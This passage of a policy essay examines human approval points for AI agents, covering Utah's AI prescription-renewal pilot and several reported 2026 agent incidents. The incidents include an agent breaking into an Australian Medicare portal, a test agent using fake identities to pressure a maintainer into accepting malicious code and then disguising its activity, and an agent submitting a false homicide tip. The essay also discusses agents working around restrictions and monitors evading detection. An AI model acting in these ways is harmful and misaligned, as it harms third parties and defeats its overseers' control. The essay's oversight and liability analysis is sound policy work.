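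A sector is easier to define in a statute than irreversibility, and its regulator often knows the equipment. But infrastructure is where denying by default can do the most harm. If pressure is rising in a pipe and nobody answers the agent's request, the pipe may burst while the agent waits. A rule for infrastructure has to specify a safe action for each kind of emergency, such as opening a relief valve, and let the agent or a simpler device take it without permission.

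### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal law technically don't allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant such temporary waivers so the state can test a product before writing permanent rules.

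Suppose Walter needs more of his blood pressure tablets. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed, he first proves his identity and photographs the bottle. The system looks for a newer prescription in a database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If his answers fit the medical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or the case is complicated, it must send him to a doctor. Walter can also ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

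The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Renewals | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later renewals | 5–10% each month, afterwards |

The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, a category that includes many addictive drugs. It may renew only medicines on a set list. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the list has 191 medicines and that the company left out injectable drugs for safety. The list still includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can be dangerous if an interaction with another drug is missed.

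The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started, and in a letter of 20 April it asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse.

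The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for phase one, but the board was worried about what came later. Doctronic's proposal to the state had a better answer, which was that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is the alternative, a system that asks Walter eight kinds of question may be an improvement. The proposal also noted that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

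### What the record shows so far

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that the office had heard of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Where the system and the physicians had disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate. An outside security test had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

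Fierce Healthcare describes figures that the state released in May for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the others, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The system sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

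Out of every 100 requests, about two were renewals that neither physician would approve on the information available, and about nine were referrals that a physician thought unnecessary. That is a sensible balance for a new system, and the physicians' requests for more information suggest that they read the files. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on what the system had gathered. If the system had failed to ask Walter about his dizziness, the physician would not have known about it either. The state has since started an independent review.

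If careful physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 250 patients in phase one, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 100,000 renewals a year, that would be 1,200 dangerous ones. If they still found none after all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. Phase one would almost certainly reveal an error that affects one patient in 50, but it has only about a 12% chance of revealing one that affects one in 2,000.

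Phase three protects an individual patient even less. If five of a month's 1,000 renewals are wrong and physicians check 10% of them, they have only about a 41% chance of seeing even one of the errors. By the time they do, the patient may have taken the pills. Sampling can reveal that the system is getting worse over several months, but it can't replace an approval point.

The agreement also lists how often Doctronic and physicians agree as a benchmark but sets no passing score, so it is unclear whether 91% is enough to move on. The Utah Department of Commerce says that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety first, and the trial was still in phase one after seven months, so the state does not seem to end phase one automatically after 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check 10% of cases in phase two, while the agreement calls for checking all of them. The plan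 can also change, because the office's director may amend it in writing.

A track record also covers only the version of the system that was tested. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many referrals too cautious. The tuned system might be better, but the physicians would have tested a stricter one. The agreement lets Doctronic keep updating its AI without returning to phase one. A legal standard based on a track record should require that return, at least after a switch to a new model or a change in how readily the system approves renewals.

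### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Utah's waiver is much narrower than a safe harbour. The state's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, as long as the company follows the agreement. Patients keep every legal remedy they had before. Doctronic is responsible for monitoring and operating the system and must cover claims against the state agencies that granted the waiver. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

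Under one clause, the division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if that doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. This avoids one form of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the state does not treat the named doctor as having made a decision. But the clause protects the doctor only from discipline, so a harmed patient could still sue.

It is uncertain whether the patient could recover damages from Doctronic on the same terms. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not worked this out, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

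Utah is now drafting a general law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft dated 24 November, intended for the 2027 legislative session. Under it, a company would be liable as a healthcare provider and could be sued for malpractice. The draft distinguishes three kinds of system. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a clinician decides. A "directive" system may act before a clinician looks at the case, provided it follows written instructions approved in advance. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it, and the draft lists five things that do not count as meaningful review.

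Doctronic's system would probably be assistive in phase one and directive in phase two. In phase three, when physicians never look at most renewals, it might well count as autonomous. The definition of meaningful review would make it hard for the company to present a monthly sample as approval.

Utah has moved on to riskier decisions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes other new trials, including one in physical therapy after childbirth. Outside evaluators should help, since a company's own physicians have an interest in reaching the next phase.

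### Should the law require approval of every action?

Consider the agent that takes 5,000 actions a day again, and assume that a person needs 20 seconds to look at each one.

| Rule | Reviews before the action | Reviews afterwards | Time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve irreversible actions | 40 | None | 13 minutes |
| Approve every action, as SB 833 might require | 5,000 | None | 28 hours |
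| Review a 5–10% sample, as in Utah's phase three | Only referred cases | 250–500 | 1.4–2.8 hours |

Anthropic argues against laws that prescribe a particular form of oversight, such as approval of every action. It expects such laws to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and thinks lawmakers should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its main evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code supervise differently from beginners. Beginners let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, which rises to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), versus 5% for newer users.

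Anthropic has a commercial reason to oppose mandatory stops, but the numbers support its conclusion about approving every action, since few companies could pay for 28 hours of review per agent per day. The evidence is weaker for its alternative, which is to keep people in a position to intervene. The most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These users were steering the work, and the study does not show that they stopped dangerous actions. Being in a position to intervene also would not have helped much at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

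The same study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic recommends training agents to recognise when they are uncertain, which would help with Ruth's ambiguous date. But an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask, so a law could hardly rely on this training.

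There is also a good case for firm rules. Suppose a hospital's agent deletes 3,000 patient records. If the law requires staff to be able to intervene, the hospital can produce a dashboard, a stop button and a training certificate, and a court may need two years to decide whether they were enough. If the law requires a person to approve any deletion of more than 100 records, an inspector can check the log in an afternoon, before anyone has lost anything. A smaller hospital without lawyers also knows how to comply.

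Such a rule doesn't have to cover every action, so Anthropic's objection mostly doesn't apply to it. A legislature could count deletions over a whole day so that an agent couldn't evade the limit by deleting in batches of 99. It could also require the hospital to test its approvers with planted errors.

The three designs also work better together. A regulator could choose the sector, list the irreversible actions in it that need approval, and shorten the list for a system that has proved reliable. Utah, for example, might let the AI renew allergy tablets without a physician's approval after 1,250 patients, but still require approval for blood thinners.

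### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

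Disclosure and independent checks would add something that SB 833 apparently lost and that Utah started late. But "control" could mean almost any arrangement compared here. The proposal does not specify whether a person must approve an action, watch it or only set limits beforehand, or which actions and sectors matter most. It also does not specify what evidence would justify supervising a system less, or who could penalise a company that ignored the principle. One government that signed the compact could count Utah's third phase as human control because a physician looks at one renewal in ten or twenty, while another could require a physician to approve every renewal.

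## Agent incidents of 2026 that no approval point had foreseen

Singapore's triggers, SB 833 and Utah's trial all require someone to decide in advance which actions, sectors or cases need human approval. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute were running internally or in tests took actions that nobody had prepared for. One agent broke into an Australian health data portal, another tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, and a third sent the police a false tip about a murder.

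### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal, run by Services Australia, publishes health statistics that anyone can view without an account. The agent found a flaw in it, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

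OpenAI and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Albanese also said that the agent had written files to an internal server. OpenAI did not confirm this publicly, although its earlier email to Services Australia had mentioned the test file. The breach probably affected the agency's staff most, since they had to investigate it and repair the portal.

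Information Age's account of that morning does not mention anyone whose approval the agent needed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia learned of it from OpenAI's email of 10 September.

### The UK security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

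AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people, and an agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

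Nobody at AISI had to approve the conduct, which began on 25 July and continued until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

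### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the agent reached a police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. The agent left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

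*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of the agent's instructions. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions therefore gave the agent no reason to stop, and no person had to approve the tip.

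Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the police website marked the agent's false tip as spam and never forwarded it. If the police had received it, a detective might have spent hours looking for a witness who did not exist, and the victim's family might have heard of a new lead. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the agent sent it.

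### Harmful actions that look routine

Anthropic's instructions sensibly listed dangerous actions, but the tip would still have gone out even if Anthropic had required approval for everything on the list. Singapore's wider list includes sending messages, so it arguably covers the tip, but software would have to recognise the form as a message and not, for example, a search box. If an agent submits 500 forms a day and 490 of them are searches, a reviewer who must approve every form has 490 harmless requests to read. Requiring approval only for forms that contain personal details would let the tip through, because the agent had left those fields blank.

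A list of permitted websites would not have prevented the Australian incident either, because anyone setting up an agent to research the country's medical spending would put the official Medicare statistics on the list. The agent also used the same interface as the public, so a check of the address alone would have shown only another query to a statistics service. IMDA's trigger for atypical behaviour might have caught it, if the software could distinguish normal queries from unusual ones.

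The UK incident was easier to foresee. Proposing a code change is routine for a coding agent, but AISI could have required approval for any message to someone outside the test. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. A list of approval points can therefore become outdated when a new model can do things the last one couldn't.

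One alternative to listing actions is to watch for a pattern of conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated check for internal security tests. When a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who doesn't have to decide on the action in advance. The check would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, since that agent was supposed to be on the internet and didn't try to escape. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in its October report in testing, but by then it knew what to look for.

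### The maintainer who refused

In the UK test, a maintainer of the project, who didn't work for AISI, stopped the most serious attack. They recognised the code as malicious and refused it, despite pressure from the agent's invented identities. Anthropic's paid testers, by comparison, approved about six out of seven dangerous commands.

The maintainer's position probably helped. Maintainers know their own code and can judge what a change would do to it, whereas the testers were working in a test environment on somebody else's task. Maintainers also have a stake in the result, because malicious code would harm their users. They can easily refuse a change, since the project stays as it is until they accept one and they lose nothing by turning down work they never requested. Grigorev, by contrast, wanted his clean-up finished. A maintainer also presumably sees far fewer proposals in a day than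 a developer with a coding agent sees permission prompts.

This was only one refusal, and AISI warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". A more tired maintainer might have given in. Refusing can also harm the maintainer. In Yao's account, an agent published a personal attack on the maintainer after the project rejected its code.

The case suggests requiring approval from the person who would be harmed. If Dana's agent had needed Martin Hale's approval, he would have spotted the false conviction at once. But the same rule would let a mayor block a true story about corruption. When the affected person has a legitimate interest in stopping a lawful action, giving them a chance to respond beforehand is safer than giving them a veto.

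Approval by the affected party also shifts the work of review to that party. Suppose a company's agent sends the same proposed change to 200 projects, and each maintainer needs 15 minutes to review it. The maintainers spend 50 unpaid hours in total, while the company could have checked the change once in half an hour. The company's burden under Hand's formula is far smaller, so the maintainers' review should not excuse the company from doing its own.

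Many recipients have no such review. The Medicare portal exists to answer anonymous queries, and no clerk could approve each one. The police site's spam filter worked, but a stricter one might also discard a true tip from a frightened witness who leaves the name blank. Review by the recipient works best where the recipient already decides what to accept, as maintainers and editors do.

### Persistence, recklessness or intent

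Ayres and Balkin's premise that AI programs lack human-like intentions is harder to accept after the UK test. If a person had invented supporters, pressed a stranger to accept harmful code and then disguised the evidence, a jury would probably conclude that they had acted intentionally.

AISI attributes the behavior to the agent trying to complete its task. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI calls the deception "a by-product of pursuing the task". An engineer quoted by SecurityBrief UK also saw the behavior as goal-seeking rather than a loss of control.

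Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) took a similar view of separate incidents reported in July. In one, a model recognised that it had entered an account unrelated to its exercise and stopped. It evidently acted on what it had found out, and behaviour like this is one reason people say that someone else knows something.

AISI could not be certain when the UK agent understood that its actions were real. Its early analysis found mixed evidence about how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. In the summer's incidents, the models were first told that their environment was simulated, and Anthropic's preliminary view was that they may have explained away later evidence that it was real. If a person had believed they were in a simulation, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they knew the harm was real.

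Anthropic's explanations use the language of mental states. In August it named "motivated reasoning" and "recklessness" as the two main failures in the summer's incidents. By recklessness it meant a willingness to take harmful actions on the real internet to achieve a narrow goal. The Model Penal Code's definition also requires conscious disregard of a risk, so Anthropic did not concede recklessness in the legal sense, though a plaintiff's lawyer could still quote the statement.

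Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases it covers, including the Philadelphia tip, in milder terms. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's tentative explanation for the tip is that Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

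Persistence could also explain why the UK agent kept looking for a way to get its code accepted. It explains less well why the agent made its earlier activity look harmless, unless hiding the attempt was another way to finish the task. Whatever the cause, a person at an approval point can't safely rely on an agent's account of what it is doing.

Under an objective standard, a court would ask what a careful organisation would have done, so it would not need to choose among these explanations. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so adding them to this one would probably have been a small burden. AISI could argue that the conduct was unforeseeable, since it says it had never seen these risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Each published report weakens that defence for the next organisation, and anyone who leaves an unfiltered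 agent on the open internet in 2027 will have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected it to contact strangers.

Negligence law has a different weakness here, since it only compensates harm. Services Australia might try to recover the cost of its investigation, but the maintainer and the Philadelphia police would have little to claim. A rule that penalises firms for inadequate controls, like the SEC's market access rule, could apply even when luck or a spam filter prevented the damage.

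### Twelve weeks before anyone told them

| Incident | Agent acted | Organisation noticed | Organisation told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| UK security test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, which hosted the project, before AISI's report of 4 August |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, according to the police |

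Services Australia did not hear about the breach for 83 days, and the Philadelphia police did not hear about the tip for 81. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

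If a law had required notice within three days of discovery, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Anthropic would have had to contact the police by 1 October, only six days earlier than it did, because 72 of the 81 days of delay passed before it noticed the tip. A notification deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, because an organisation that rarely checks its logs will find few incidents to report. AISI noticed within three days because it was monitoring the data that left its systems, although it wasn't monitoring the agents themselves.

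The recipient can also lose time. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, where Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. A notification rule should name a contact who will read the message immediately.

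The Australian government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the incidents also raised wider questions about liability and disclosure standards. So far the public depends heavily on what companies choose to look for and publish. For example, the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records but learned what it was only when Anthropic told them. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

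### Cutting off the internet

After finding the Philadelphia tip and similar cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It did not add an approval point for forms. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for an evaluation instead of granting it by default.

AISI's change still requires a human decision, but once per evaluation instead of once per action. A person decides whether the test needs the live internet, which is a specific question they have time to answer. This decision can prevent a false murder tip even if nobody foresaw that an agent might send one.

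Cutting off an agent's internet connection suits testing better than ordinary use. Anthropic's agent could have practised on saved copies of web pages, where submitting a form does nothing, and AISI could have downloaded the tools its agents needed beforehand. OpenAI's agent could have done some of its research with saved reports. But a customer's agent that books flights or answers email needs a connection, so its provider has to rely on narrower limits, monitoring and approval.

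A block can also fail without anyone noticing. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which models reached real systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly open to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the environment's isolation. It now asks evaluators to verify the isolation before each evaluation, state the permitted targets in the prompt and check that the task is solvable. A monitor should also end the exercise and alert a person if an agent goes beyond its scope.

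When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing these warnings.
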